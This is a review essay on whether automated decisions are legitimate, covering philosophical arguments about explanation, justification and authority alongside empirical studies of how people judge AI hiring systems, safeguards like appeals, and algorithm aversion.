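Explanations can also give institutions more control over people. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk discusses "counterfactual" explanations, which tell a person what would have changed the result. If a child-protection system told parents they could keep their child by moving house or beginning mental health treatment, they would know how to keep the child but would have little choice except to obey advice they could not question. Pamuk therefore prefers public justifications of the whole system, based on standards that citizens have set through politics.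 Vredenburgh's proposal partly avoids this problem because it includes the reasons for a rule as well as instructions for satisfying it.

### Justifiable or transparent?

People who put outcomes first can also agree that those subject to a decision need reasons for it, but deny that the reasons must describe how the algorithm worked. An algorithm is transparent if people can see how it works, and justifiable if its decision comes with an account of why the decision is correct, even if that account has nothing to do with how the algorithm reached it.

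Suppose a man with late-stage cancer has to choose between chemotherapy, which might give him a few more years, and palliative care, which would only keep him comfortable. He lives for meals with his community, and chemotherapy would take away his enjoyment of food. An algorithm recommends palliative care, partly because his ethnicity is correlated with such preferences. If the system were transparent, it would reveal that his ethnicity counted, and he might well reject good advice as a result. A justifiable system would point out chemotherapy's effect on his enjoyment of food, which he and his doctor had both overlooked.

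Supporters of justifiability imagine an opaque algorithm that makes the recommendation, a second one that builds the case for it, and a person who checks that case. If the recommendation is wrong, the case will probably contain a factual error or a bad inference, which an expert has some chance of spotting. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) also want to put explainability "in its place", although they regard the opacity of AI as a serious problem.

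A good justification can hide a bad procedure. Suppose a bank's algorithm rejects a Black applicant with a credit score of 680 on the grounds that his score is below 720. That standard would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, but the algorithm rejects similar White applicants only when they score below 660. Each refusal letter would look sensible, and only comparing them would reveal the discrimination.

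Supporters reply that auditors can make that comparison, and would need to even if they could read the algorithm, since bias is rarely obvious from a model's inner workings. They add that we can't read human officials' minds either, so we judge officials by whether they give good reasons and apply them consistently. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* uses the same comparison between officials and AI to defend stricter demands on AI. It argues that bureaucracies have to give reasons precisely because the people in them are inscrutable, so the inscrutability of human minds doesn't excuse software from giving reasons.

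The reply seems right that inner workings are often the wrong thing to disclose. But the reply works only if somebody collects and compares the justifications, which a rejected borrower cannot do, and if the person checking them can overrule the algorithm in practice. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) reaches a similar position on procedural grounds. It argues that opaque systems may support even high-risk decisions, as long as people can still explain the decisions and do more than check the software's output.

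### Authority

A justification shows at most that a decision was right. It leaves open whether the person who made it had any business doing so. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks three questions about power: what people use it for, how they use it, and who holds it. A benefit office that makes correct decisions answers only the "what" question. The argument runs:

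1. Governing people is permissible only if those who govern follow proper procedures and have the right to govern, except when some extremely valuable goal leaves no alternative.
2. Neither condition holds unless the community can check that it does.
3. The community cannot check without explanations of how decisions are made and who makes them.
4. So those who govern with software owe the community such explanations.

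The second premise needs the most defence, since an official might have the right to decide but be unable to prove it. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and tells only them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. According to Lazar, you have no reason to obey, because the town's attempt to give the constables authority has failed. The constable differs from a police officer who has lost her badge and merely lacks evidence of her authority, because the badge belongs to a system that people can check and the town has no such system.

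Lazar and Mashaw differ on who may complain. Lazar accepts that a claimant whom the office correctly refused will often have no valid complaint. The wrong is done to the whole community, which has a right to decide who governs it and how. The office could therefore meet Lazar's requirement by explaining its system to any reasonably competent citizen, or in sensitive cases to elected representatives, without writing to each claimant. Lazar's argument supports published rules and a record of who authorised what more directly than it supports individual explanations. It also applies better to governments and large online platforms than to a single call centre, which hardly governs its applicants.

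An obvious objection is that most patients would choose the more effective of two treatments even if nobody knew why it worked better. One of Lazar's two replies is that the same reasoning would justify a wise dictator, whom people would still have good reason to overthrow. This will persuade only those who already think democracy has value apart from its results. People who believe that competence alone gives a right to rule will accept that the wise dictator is justified, or say that real dictators do not stay wise.

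The other reply is more useful, because even people who care only about outcomes can accept it. Medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that doctor and patient share. Many uses of AI lack all three. When a judge detains a defendant because software predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. In such cases, a claim that the software is more accurate is hard to check, so accepting an opaque system means trusting whoever runs it.

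### Disagreement about what is better

So far there has been a correct decision to reach, even if it was hard to identify. Sometimes people disagree about what a better outcome would be. The philosopher Iason Gabriel made this central to the question of which values AI systems should follow, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The argument can be put like this:

1. People hold different moral views, and no one can prove their own to everyone else's satisfaction.
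2. A developer who builds one contested view into a system that everyone uses imposes it on those who disagree.
3. People have reason to accept principles that come from a fair process, even if they would have chosen others.
4. So developers should look for fair principles that people with different views can endorse, and not for the one true morality.

Gabriel considered several ways to find such principles, including looking for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society; and combining people's views by voting. Choosing values is more like Rawls's fair bet than his criminal trial. Kaplow's calculation helps little here because it needs a figure for the harm of a wrong decision, and people disagree about which decisions are wrong.

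However, people also disagree about which procedures are fair. Some would give every person one vote, while others would protect minorities from the majority. Settling this disagreement by a vote would assume that the first group is right. A defender of fair procedures can reply that somebody has to choose the AI's values anyway. A process that many people find acceptable, with limits to protect basic rights, is easier to justify to those who lose than a private decision by the developer.

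Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried out such a process, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles. The researchers asked about 1,000 American adults what the principles should be. Participants proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. The researchers selected statements with wide support, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. They compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own list.

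The two models did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, so letting the public write the rules did not measurably reduce performance. The public's model also showed less bias on all nine social dimensions that the researchers tested. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes public rule-writing as a step towards more democratic AI, but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. People outside the United States also had no vote on the rules. The results do not show how much the voters influenced the model's behaviour, because *C3AI* (2025) points out that earlier work had not investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle.

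Comparing the models also could not show whether people who lost a vote would accept the rules. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied this by having 181 online workers in the United States vote on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, using race and gender in hiring, and giving domestic applicants priority over foreign ones. About half had already told an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. In a separate split, about half explored a chart that placed interviewees by their predicted support for the proposal, and heard recordings of people with low, medium and high support describing their experiences. Everyone then learned that the vote had gone against them.

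| Outcome | Effect of the chart, in standard deviations | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the group reached the decision | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

People who saw the chart trusted the decision more without coming to agree with it, as one would hope given the argument from disagreement. But these figures are for people who had not been interviewed. Among those who had, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The effect on willingness to abide by the decision is also uncertain, and participants gave up nothing by saying they would comply.

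The experiment measured perceived legitimacy, and the participants' trust was misplaced. The researchers had fixed every result in advance and had chosen which interviewees appeared on the chart to match those results. One person who had not seen the chart suspected that the process was "rigged".

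## Do people judge an AI decision by its accuracy or by its procedure?

People judge AI decisions by both accuracy and procedure. When job seekers choose in advance between hiring systems, having a human make the decision matters to them about as much as a large cut in mistakes. When people judge a decision after learning its result, the result usually matters more to them than the safeguards. An appeal helps in both situations, while a bias audit makes little difference.

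It is harder to establish why people want safeguards. A job seeker might want an appeal because it could reverse a mistake, as Thibaut and Walker's theory suggests, or because refusing her one treats her as if she did not count, as Lind and Tyler's suggests. Either motive would lead her to say she wants an appeal, so asking her whether she wants one cannot separate them. Wang and colleagues designed a better test, which checks whether people want an appeal more when the system makes more mistakes.

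### Choosing between hiring systems

Their method, a conjoint experiment, infers what people value from the choices they make. Participants choose between two options that each have several features, such as whether there is an appeal. A computer sets the features at random, so options with and without an appeal are otherwise the same on average. If participants pick the options with an appeal more often, the appeal must be the reason.

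In 2026 Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States to choose which of two hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. Each participant made eight of these choices. In one example, the AI in System A decides alone, wrongly rejects about 10% of qualified applicants and gives no explanation. In System B, a human decides after seeing the AI's suggestions and applicants get an explanation, but about 30% of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected. Both systems offer an opt-out and an appeal, and neither has a bias audit. Someone who picks System B accepts three times as many wrongful rejections in exchange for a human decision and an explanation.

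| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that applicants chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among those who pass AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 |

Applicants chose systems with an appeal 58% of the time and systems without one 42% of the time. They cared less about the bias audit than about any other safeguard, perhaps because a rejected applicant can't use an audit in her own case.

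The effect of accuracy depends on the error rates that the researchers chose to compare, so the table does not show that human involvement and accuracy are equally important in general. If they had compared 30% with 28%, accuracy would have looked unimportant, and if they had compared 60% with 1%, it would probably have had the largest effect. The effects are also averages over people who may disagree. About 77% of participants chose systems with human involvement more often than systems without it, but each participant made only eight choices, which is too few to infer much about any one person.

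### How much should an appeal be worth?

If the system wrongly rejects 10% of 100 qualified job applicants, an appeal can help at most 10 people, compared with 30 if it wrongly rejects 30%. Someone who values an appeal only because it corrects mistakes should therefore value it about three times as much in the second case.

The results make it possible to estimate roughly how large this difference should have been. Each percentage point off the rate of wrongful rejections made applicants about 1.4 points more likely to choose a system. If the system wrongly rejects e% of qualified applicants, and applicants expect an appeal to rescue a share s of those people, the appeal should raise the chance of choosing the system by about

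1.4 × s × e

If applicants expected an appeal to reverse half of wrongful rejections, its value should have risen by 14 points, from 7 at the lowest error rate to 21 at the highest. It actually rose by 0.1 points (90% confidence interval −2.0 to 2.2). Even if applicants expected an appeal to reverse only one in ten wrongful rejections, its value should have risen by nearly 3 points, which is outside that interval.

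The opt-out and the explanation also kept roughly the same value as errors rose. The result for the bias audit is less informative. Wang and colleagues decided in advance to treat any change of less than 5 points as negligible, but the audit was worth only 6.8 points to begin with. Its value could have risen by as much as 3.2 points, almost half, and the change would still have counted as negligible. For the appeal and the opt-out, the change is also negligible under a stricter limit of 3 points.

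Human involvement did not become more valuable either as the system made more errors. It was worth about 29 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% or 20% of qualified applicants, and 24 points at 30%. Wang and colleagues give this drop little weight because it is no longer statistically significant under a different standard model.

Comparing the two kinds of human involvement provides another check. Only a person who decides every case can accept a good applicant whom the AI would have rejected. Applicants who wanted a human to catch the AI's mistakes should have strongly preferred this to having a human decide after AI screening, especially when mistakes were common. They preferred it by only 3 points, and the gap did not grow with the error rate. They may have cared more about having a human responsible for the decision than about having one check the rejections, or many may not have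 noticed the difference between the two arrangements.

### Do applicants value procedure for its own sake?

These results are evidence against the simplest version of the error-correction theory. They are consistent with the view that people value procedure partly for its own sake, but also with other explanations.

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why applicants might not value an appeal more as a system's error rate rises. Applicants may trust the appeals less, since an employer that tolerates bad software might also run bad appeals. They may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. In either case, applicants could still care only about mistakes.

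Two simpler explanations are also possible. Applicants may have assumed that the stated error rate already took appeals into account, so an appeal would not lower it further. Or they may not have calculated how many errors an appeal would correct, and might have just counted it as a point in a system's favour when comparing two columns of features. They would then value an appeal equally whatever the other features were, whether or not they cared about respect.

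The survey also made safeguards look better than they often are. It described an appeal only as "available", without saying how long it would take, how much effort it would need or how often it would succeed, so applicants could imagine a quick and careful review. They could not reject both systems, and no job depended on their answers. The lowest error rate was 10%, so an appeal always had some mistakes to correct. Including a system that made almost none would have been a better test.

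The older experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley on speaking after a decision is more direct evidence that people care about more than influencing the result, but its participants were students. Wang and colleagues studied job seekers, three-quarters of whom said an AI system had evaluated them before. Together, the two experiments make it fairly likely that people want safeguards only partly to correct errors. They don't show whether the other reasons are a wish for respect, distrust of unaccountable companies or something else.

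### When people know how the decision turned out

Job seekers in this experiment chose between systems before any system had judged them. When other researchers asked about decisions with known results, safeguards usually mattered much less to the people they asked.

*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys in which people in the United States judged short descriptions of business decisions. Each survey had 384 to 538 respondents, who each judged 20 to 30 descriptions. In some, a computer program decided who got a job at a grocery store by predicting who would do well there. Depending on the survey, the description might also say that the applicant did not get the job, that the program partly used race and ethnicity, or that the applicant could appeal to a review board. Other descriptions were about online adverts, song recommendations, insurance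 claims and video removal.

Respondents then rated perceived legitimacy by moving a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate". The table gives the range of each effect across the surveys of automated decisions that included it.

| Feature | Compared with | Effect on perceived legitimacy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The program partly used race and ethnicity | It used online activity | −40 to −47 |
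| The program partly used the day of the week | It used online activity | −23 to −35 |
| The result was bad for the person | The result was good | −15 to −44 |
| Appeal | Notice | +1 to +8 |
| Yearly bias audit by an outside firm | Notice | −3 to +3 |
| A professional oversees the program | Notice | −6 to 0 |
| Impact assessment | Notice | −7 to −2 |

An impact assessment, a company's own study of how a system might affect people, never did better than just telling people that a computer had made the decision. Only the appeal had a positive effect in every survey that included it, but in the two surveys that also mentioned race and the day of the week, that effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

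The appeal raised ratings most when the result was bad. Respondents gave bad results an average rating of −4 with no safeguard and 18 with an appeal. For good results, the averages were 33 without an appeal and 36 with one. This fits Brockner and Wiesenfeld's 1996 review of fairness research, which found that procedure matters most to people whose results are unfavourable. But a bad result with an appeal still scored well below a good result without one. For decisions that used race, an appeal raised the average rating only from −34 to −32.

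Martin and Waldman conclude that lawmakers should consider limiting what data algorithms may use and what companies may use them for, instead of relying on procedural safeguards. Their results support this for race, where an appeal clearly did not repair the damage. The results are weaker evidence that people care more about accuracy than about procedure, because the surveys did not vary accuracy. A decision to reject a job applicant may be correct even though the result is bad for the applicant.

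Using race or the day of the week is also partly a matter of procedure. Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure include keeping out bias and relying on good information. By that standard, a program that rejects people because it is Tuesday has a bad procedure, even if it happens to reject the right people. So the penalties for using race and the day of the week, the two largest that concern the program's reasoning, could equally be evidence that people care a great deal about how a decision is made.

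### What does a safeguard replace?

The effects of safeguards in these surveys also look small partly because Martin and Waldman mainly compared them with notice. An audit with an effect of zero is therefore no better than notice, but it may still have value. In their surveys, Wang and colleagues compared an appeal with an explicit statement that none was available, which makes the appeal look more effective.

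Waldman and Martin used the same scale in a companion study, *Governing algorithmic decisions* (also 2022), which covered government decisions about potholes, school funding, police patrols, health services and parole. They told respondents that between 10% and 50% of the decisions were wrong. Among the 294 people who judged automated decisions, every extra 10 percentage points of error lowered perceived legitimacy by about 11 points.

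This time, the organisation in some descriptions neither notified citizens nor oversaw the program. Those decisions scored 23 points lower than decisions with notice, about the same difference as 20 extra percentage points of error would make. A human overseer added another 11 points, so decisions with an overseer scored about 34 points higher than decisions with no safeguard. That difference is slightly larger than the effect of 30 extra percentage points of error. By this measure, procedure looks much more important than in the surveys of business decisions.

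The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of notice. Saying that an organisation notifies no one and provides no oversight sounds like an admission of wrongdoing, and people might react less strongly to a description that didn't mention safeguards. The benefit is probably between zero and 23 points, which is too wide a range to guide policy.

The two studies also found different effects of human oversight. A professional overseer did better than notice for government decisions but not for business ones, likely in part because the government decisions were more serious. The overseer added 19 points for parole, 17 for policing and 13 for health services, but only about 2 for potholes. The business surveys included song recommendations and adverts, where few people would see much need for professional oversight. But they also included hiring and insurance, so seriousness may not fully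 explain the difference.

### People tend to call favourable decisions fair

Most respondents in these surveys had nothing to lose, since the person who did not get the grocery job was imaginary. An earlier experiment in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) had participants judge a decision about themselves.

The participants worked on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers told them that the site was testing an algorithm to decide who should receive a "Masters" qualification, which gives workers access to tasks that often pay better. Participants read how the algorithm worked, entered their worker ID and received a pass or fail result. The researchers actually assigned these results at random, and told participants so afterwards.

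The 579 people in the analysis then rated the algorithm's fairness from 1 to 7. Those who failed rated it 1.04 points lower than those who passed. Some participants also saw a table showing much higher error rates for some groups than for others, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. They rated the algorithm 0.40 points lower than people who saw nearly equal error rates. Failing the test lowered ratings more than twice as much as evidence of bias did.

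People tend to think a decision is fairer when it benefits them, an effect psychologists call outcome favourability. This may not be pure selfishness, because about three-quarters of participants expected to pass, and someone who is sure she deserves to pass has some reason to think an algorithm that fails her is inaccurate. But participants who expected to fail also rated the algorithm as fairer when they passed. By their own estimate, it had probably made a mistake in their favour, so belief in its accuracy doesn't obviously explain their ratings.

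Differences in procedure explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Ratings did not clearly depend on whether the organisation published details of the algorithm, who had built it, or whether staff considered its decisions case by case. But when the algorithm was biased, publishing these details lowered ratings, perhaps because it drew attention to the bias.

This is weaker evidence against the importance of procedure than it looks, because the experiment tested a narrow range of procedures. Most concerned how the organisation had built the algorithm, and none gave participants who failed a right to challenge the result. The finding is a good reason to doubt that people will accept a bad result because a company describes its development process, but it provides little evidence about appeals.

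Users' ratings of a system's fairness can be misleading. A hiring system that accepted more people would probably be rated fairer even if it were no more accurate and offered no safeguards. Researchers comparing two systems' ratings therefore need to compare people who received the same result.

### A chance to change the result

Procedure mattered more when people could use it to change something they cared about. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied 71 people in 23 groups in a laboratory and gave each group food to divide, such as crisps, fizzy drinks and chocolate. Each person told an algorithm how much they wanted each item, and the algorithm proposed a division. Participants could keep what they received.

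Participants rated the fairness of the division three times: after seeing it, after seeing an explanation with everyone's preferences, and after a chance to change it individually and as a group. The explanation reassured some people by showing that someone else had wanted the items they disliked. Others had thought the division was fair until the explanation showed that one person's preferences had been met much less than other people's.

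The chance to change the division raised perceived fairness across the groups, although only 22% of them changed it. This seems to support the idea that people value control even when they don't use it. The interviews suggest that control also had a practical use, which was to let people check the algorithm's work. Some participants tried other divisions and found that they could not improve on the algorithm's, which improved their view of the result. One concluded, "I guess there's not a better way to arrange it." Others valued the discussion because they learned why people wanted particular items.

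The design cannot separate these explanations because everyone went through the stages in the same order and the chance to make changes came with a group discussion. Dividing snacks among people in the same room also differs greatly from applying for a job, where one applicant's successful appeal may mean another applicant loses the post. Still, the experiment shows that procedure can affect people's judgments when they have a small but real stake in the result.

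### What people assume about accuracy

Many studies of AI and fairness do not tell participants how accurate a system is. Participants then have to guess, and they may prefer one procedure only because they expect it to make fewer mistakes.

*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) reports a survey of 1,598 people in the United States about procedures for deciding where to send police patrols, which students a school should admit and where to settle refugees. Each person read about one of four procedures in all three settings, then rated its fairness and its expected accuracy from 1 to 7.

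| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human, who always makes their own assessment alongside the algorithm's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human, who usually follows the algorithm and only sometimes makes their own assessment | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants preferred a human and an algorithm working closely together, largely because they expected this arrangement to be the most accurate. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach controlled for expected accuracy, most of the preference for this arrangement over a human alone disappeared. This is consistent with people wanting human involvement to reduce mistakes.

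Participants expected an algorithm deciding alone to be about as accurate as a human, but still thought it was less fair, and taking expected accuracy into account barely changed this. So the same people seem to have liked adding a human to an algorithm mainly for the sake of accuracy, but disliked removing the human entirely for some other reason.

People may call a procedure accurate because they like it, so their accuracy ratings may not be the cause of their fairness ratings. The dislike of algorithms also depended on whom the algorithm would replace. For school admissions, a human admissions board scored 5.15 and an algorithm 4.70, but for police patrols, a human officer scored 4.51 and an algorithm 4.50. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that publicity about police violence had reduced trust in officers. If so, people value the involvement of humans they trust, rather than human involvement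 as such.

All four procedures scored above the middle of the scale, so participants thought even an algorithm deciding alone was more fair than unfair. People can therefore prefer human involvement and still accept automation.

In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) propose that people judge a system mainly against their own, often mistaken, idea of how it works. The researchers have not yet tested this.

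Another way to deal with guesses is to tell people how accurate the system is. Nussberger and colleagues did this in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in artificial intelligence* (2022), a study of how much people care about being able to understand AI decisions. According to Wang and colleagues, participants valued understanding the decisions at every level of accuracy but thought it less important when the AI was more accurate. This partly fits the error-correction theory, since a system that rarely makes mistakes needs less inspection.

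Applicants in the hiring experiment valued an explanation about equally at every error rate. This may differ from what Nussberger and colleagues found because they asked people to judge many uses of AI from the outside, whereas the applicants were choosing a system that might reject them. An onlooker can treat an explanation mainly as a way to check the AI, but a rejected applicant may also want to know what to do differently next time, which is useful to know even if the rejection was correct.

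### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in who judged the decision, what the researchers varied and what they asked. These differences explain much of the disagreement.

| Study | Who judged | What varied | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Job seekers, before any decision | Error rate and safeguards | Which system they would choose |
| Martin and Waldman | Onlookers, often after learning the result | Result, data used and safeguards | Whether the decision was legitimate |
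| Waldman and Martin | Onlookers | Error rate, data used, notice and oversight | Whether the decision was legitimate |
| Wang, Harper and Zhu | Workers who had just passed or failed | Result, group bias and how the organisation built and used the algorithm | How fair the algorithm was |
| Lee and colleagues | People dividing food they could keep | Explanation and power to change the result | How fair the division was |
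| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | People reading about government decisions | How much a human took part | How fair and accurate the procedure was |

The most important difference is probably whether people knew the result. Before a decision, a job seeker does not know whether she will need an appeal, so she has reason to want one. Afterwards, an appeal is of little use to her unless the decision was unfavourable, and in that case her disappointment affects her judgment of everything else. This would explain why safeguards influence people's choices between systems more than their ratings of decisions, even if their values are the same in both cases.

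The form of the question also affects the answers. In a conjoint experiment, people compare two systems side by side, so they can easily see that one offers an appeal and the other doesn't. When they read a description of a single decision, the appeal is one sentence among several, and they have to imagine the alternative themselves. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine applying for a loan and found that they valued explanations and a right to contest the decision, but that adding a human supervisor did not affect perceived fairness. Wang and colleagues think their own result may differ because their survey specified who made the decision, whereas the supervisor in Yurrita's study only oversaw it.

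It is less clear how much it matters whether people are judging their own case or someone else's. Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked onlookers to choose between human and algorithmic decision-makers whose performance varied. Onlookers often preferred humans, but their preferences could depend on performance and the kind of decision. Job seekers also preferred humans, so onlookers and applicants do not seem to want opposite things. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want each procedure for themselves and for the public, and the answers did not seem to differ. But imagining a decision about oneself differs from receiving one, and no study in the table randomly assigned people to be subjects or onlookers of the same decision.

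For oversight, when people are asked matters more than whether they rank accuracy or procedure higher overall. A survey of people who have not yet applied can show which safeguards they want, but not whether those safeguards would lead them to accept a rejection. Testing that requires asking rejected applicants and comparing those who had an appeal with those who did not.

### Would applicants stay away?

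Wang and colleagues also asked their job seekers about AI hiring in general. On average, participants slightly doubted that employers have the right to make hiring decisions with AI (2.85 on a scale from 1 to 5), but they were slightly inclined to apply to employers that use it (3.24 on the same scale).

The gap between the average ratings for legitimacy and willingness to apply is easy to exaggerate. A 3 may not mean the same thing on both questions. People who thought AI hiring was more legitimate were considerably more willing to apply (correlation 0.65). Only 7.8% of participants clearly doubted its legitimacy but clearly intended to apply anyway.

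Even so, those people show why employers should be careful about judging their hiring systems by the number of applications. Someone who needs a job may apply through a system she thinks has no right to judge her, especially if most employers use similar software.

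## Does perceived fairness make people adopt AI and rely on it?

People who think an AI system is unfair reject its advice more often, but in the best experiment on this question, they were no better at choosing which advice to reject. It is less clear whether perceived fairness makes people adopt a system. The best-known experiments on adoption varied what people knew about an algorithm's mistakes and how much control they had over it, not how fair it seemed.

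Accepting a decision, adopting software and relying on it are different behaviours, though all three can be called acceptance. The woman the call centre rejected accepts the result if she decides not to challenge it. The call centre adopts the software when it starts using it. A recruiter relies on the software when he follows its recommendation about a particular applicant. Any of these can happen without the others. A company can buy software that its recruiters ignore, and recruiters can follow recommendations that applicants would contest if they knew about them.

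Studies also differ in whether they measure people's opinions of a system, what people say they would do, or what they actually do. Most research on public attitudes covers only opinions and intentions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 publications, of which nearly 60% relied on surveys and another 12% on survey experiments. It defines acceptance as willingness to use AI, and notes that researchers often use "acceptance", "attitude" and "trust" interchangeably.

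### Accepting a result

Most evidence about decision subjects covers what they say they would do. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a survey experiment by the research organisation RAND, people in the United States judged decisions about employment and unemployment more harshly when an algorithm had made them than when a human had made otherwise identical ones. They thought the algorithm made more errors and was less transparent, but did not consistently think it was more biased.

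Respondents were also slightly more likely to say they would take legal action over an algorithm's decision than over a human's. So people who thought a process less fair were a little less inclined to accept its result, as one would expect. But respondents could say they would sue without bearing the expense of a lawsuit.

The best evidence about how people act is still the study of federal arbitration, in which litigants who thought the procedure was fair were more likely to accept the award. Those cases had human arbitrators, and there seems to be no similar study of people rejected by an AI system. Such a study would also need to ask people who did nothing why they didn't act, because many people who disputed their credit reports gave up while still believing the reports were wrong.

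### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The evidence about adoption is better, because researchers have watched people with money at stake choose between an algorithm and a human. The best-known experiments are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with nearly 2,400 participants.

In the first study, 361 people played the part of admissions officers at a business school. They had to forecast how well real students had done, using information such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model could make the same forecasts from the same information. Before choosing between the model and themselves, participants went through one of four introductions:

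- some saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, along with the true results;
- some made their own 15 forecasts and saw the true results;
- some did both;
- some did neither.

Everyone then made ten more forecasts. They chose beforehand whether the model's forecasts or their own would count, and each forecast that counted earned them $1 if it was within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

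People who had seen the model's results were nevertheless less likely to choose it. Their confidence in the model averaged about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.1 among people who had not seen its results. Seeing their own forecasting mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, although those mistakes were larger than the model's.

Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use a superior algorithm "algorithm aversion". They found it again when people forecast how US states would rank by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice the model's. It also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation. Most people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allow the comparison, even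 those who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results.

People who had not seen the model's results were more confident in it than in themselves, so the finding does not show a general dislike of algorithms, despite its name. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They also complain that other researchers cite an influential paper on seeing an algorithm err as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general.

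People in the experiments seem to have lost more confidence in the model's accuracy than its record justified, but the experiments don't show that they thought it was unfair. Perceived fairness may matter more in other tasks. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites earlier research in which aversion was stronger for subjective or emotional tasks because people thought that algorithms ignored individual circumstances, which is closer to a complaint about procedure.

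### A little control

The same three researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants learned the model's average error and then chose between using the model and relying only on themselves. The researchers randomly assigned how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose it.

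| Task | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose it when they could change every forecast slightly | Chose it when they could change half the forecasts by any amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test results (288 people) | 32% | 76% | 73% |
| Airline passengers (1,040 people) | 47% | 75% | 77% |

A third study, with 816 people, tested how much control people needed before they would choose a model. When they could not change its forecasts of students' test results, 47% chose it, compared with 71% when they could change each forecast by up to ten percentiles. Reducing the limit to five made no difference, and with a limit of two, 68% still chose the model. The model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, so a change of two could hardly correct its mistakes. People didn't use all the control they had. Those with a limit of ten changed the forecasts by five on average, and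 those with a limit of two by 1.3.

Letting people make small changes also improved their results, because more of them used the model and their changes could not make its forecasts much worse. Allowing unlimited changes was riskier. In the airline study, people who could freely change half the forecasts chose the model far more often than people who could change none, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall. Sele and Chugunova later found that letting a human intervene in automated decisions increased uptake but reduced accuracy.

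In a fourth study, Dietvorst and colleagues had people use the model, learn how they had done, and then choose again. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more tolerant of the model's errors and more willing to keep using it. Control had this effect even after people had seen the model make mistakes, which had made people less willing to use it in the 2015 experiments.

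These results fit the idea that people care about procedure, because people valued a small say in the forecasts much more than its effect on accuracy could justify. But control may have worked by making people feel responsible, or by reassuring them that they could prevent an absurd forecast, without making the model seem fairer. Control was also given to the forecasters, not to people affected by a forecast. An employer who lets recruiters adjust a score may make the recruiters happier with the software without benefiting applicants.

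The model predicted better than the participants in all these experiments, so getting people to use it was good. A company could presumably offer the same token control over a bad model, and people might adopt that too. The experiments also used simple statistical models with fewer than ten inputs. A current AI system can discuss its answer and revise it on request, which may make people more forgiving of its mistakes or more likely to notice them. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how many people would use such a system.

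### Using a system without trusting it

Participants in these experiments could easily refuse to use the model, but people outside the laboratory often can't, so the number of people who use a system is a poor measure of how many think it is fair. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may have little trust in a system but still have to rely on it.

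Choosing an option shows only that a person prefers it to the alternatives she has. The job seekers who doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway may simply have needed work. An employee may use an AI assistant because her manager requires it, or because she fears falling behind colleagues who use one.

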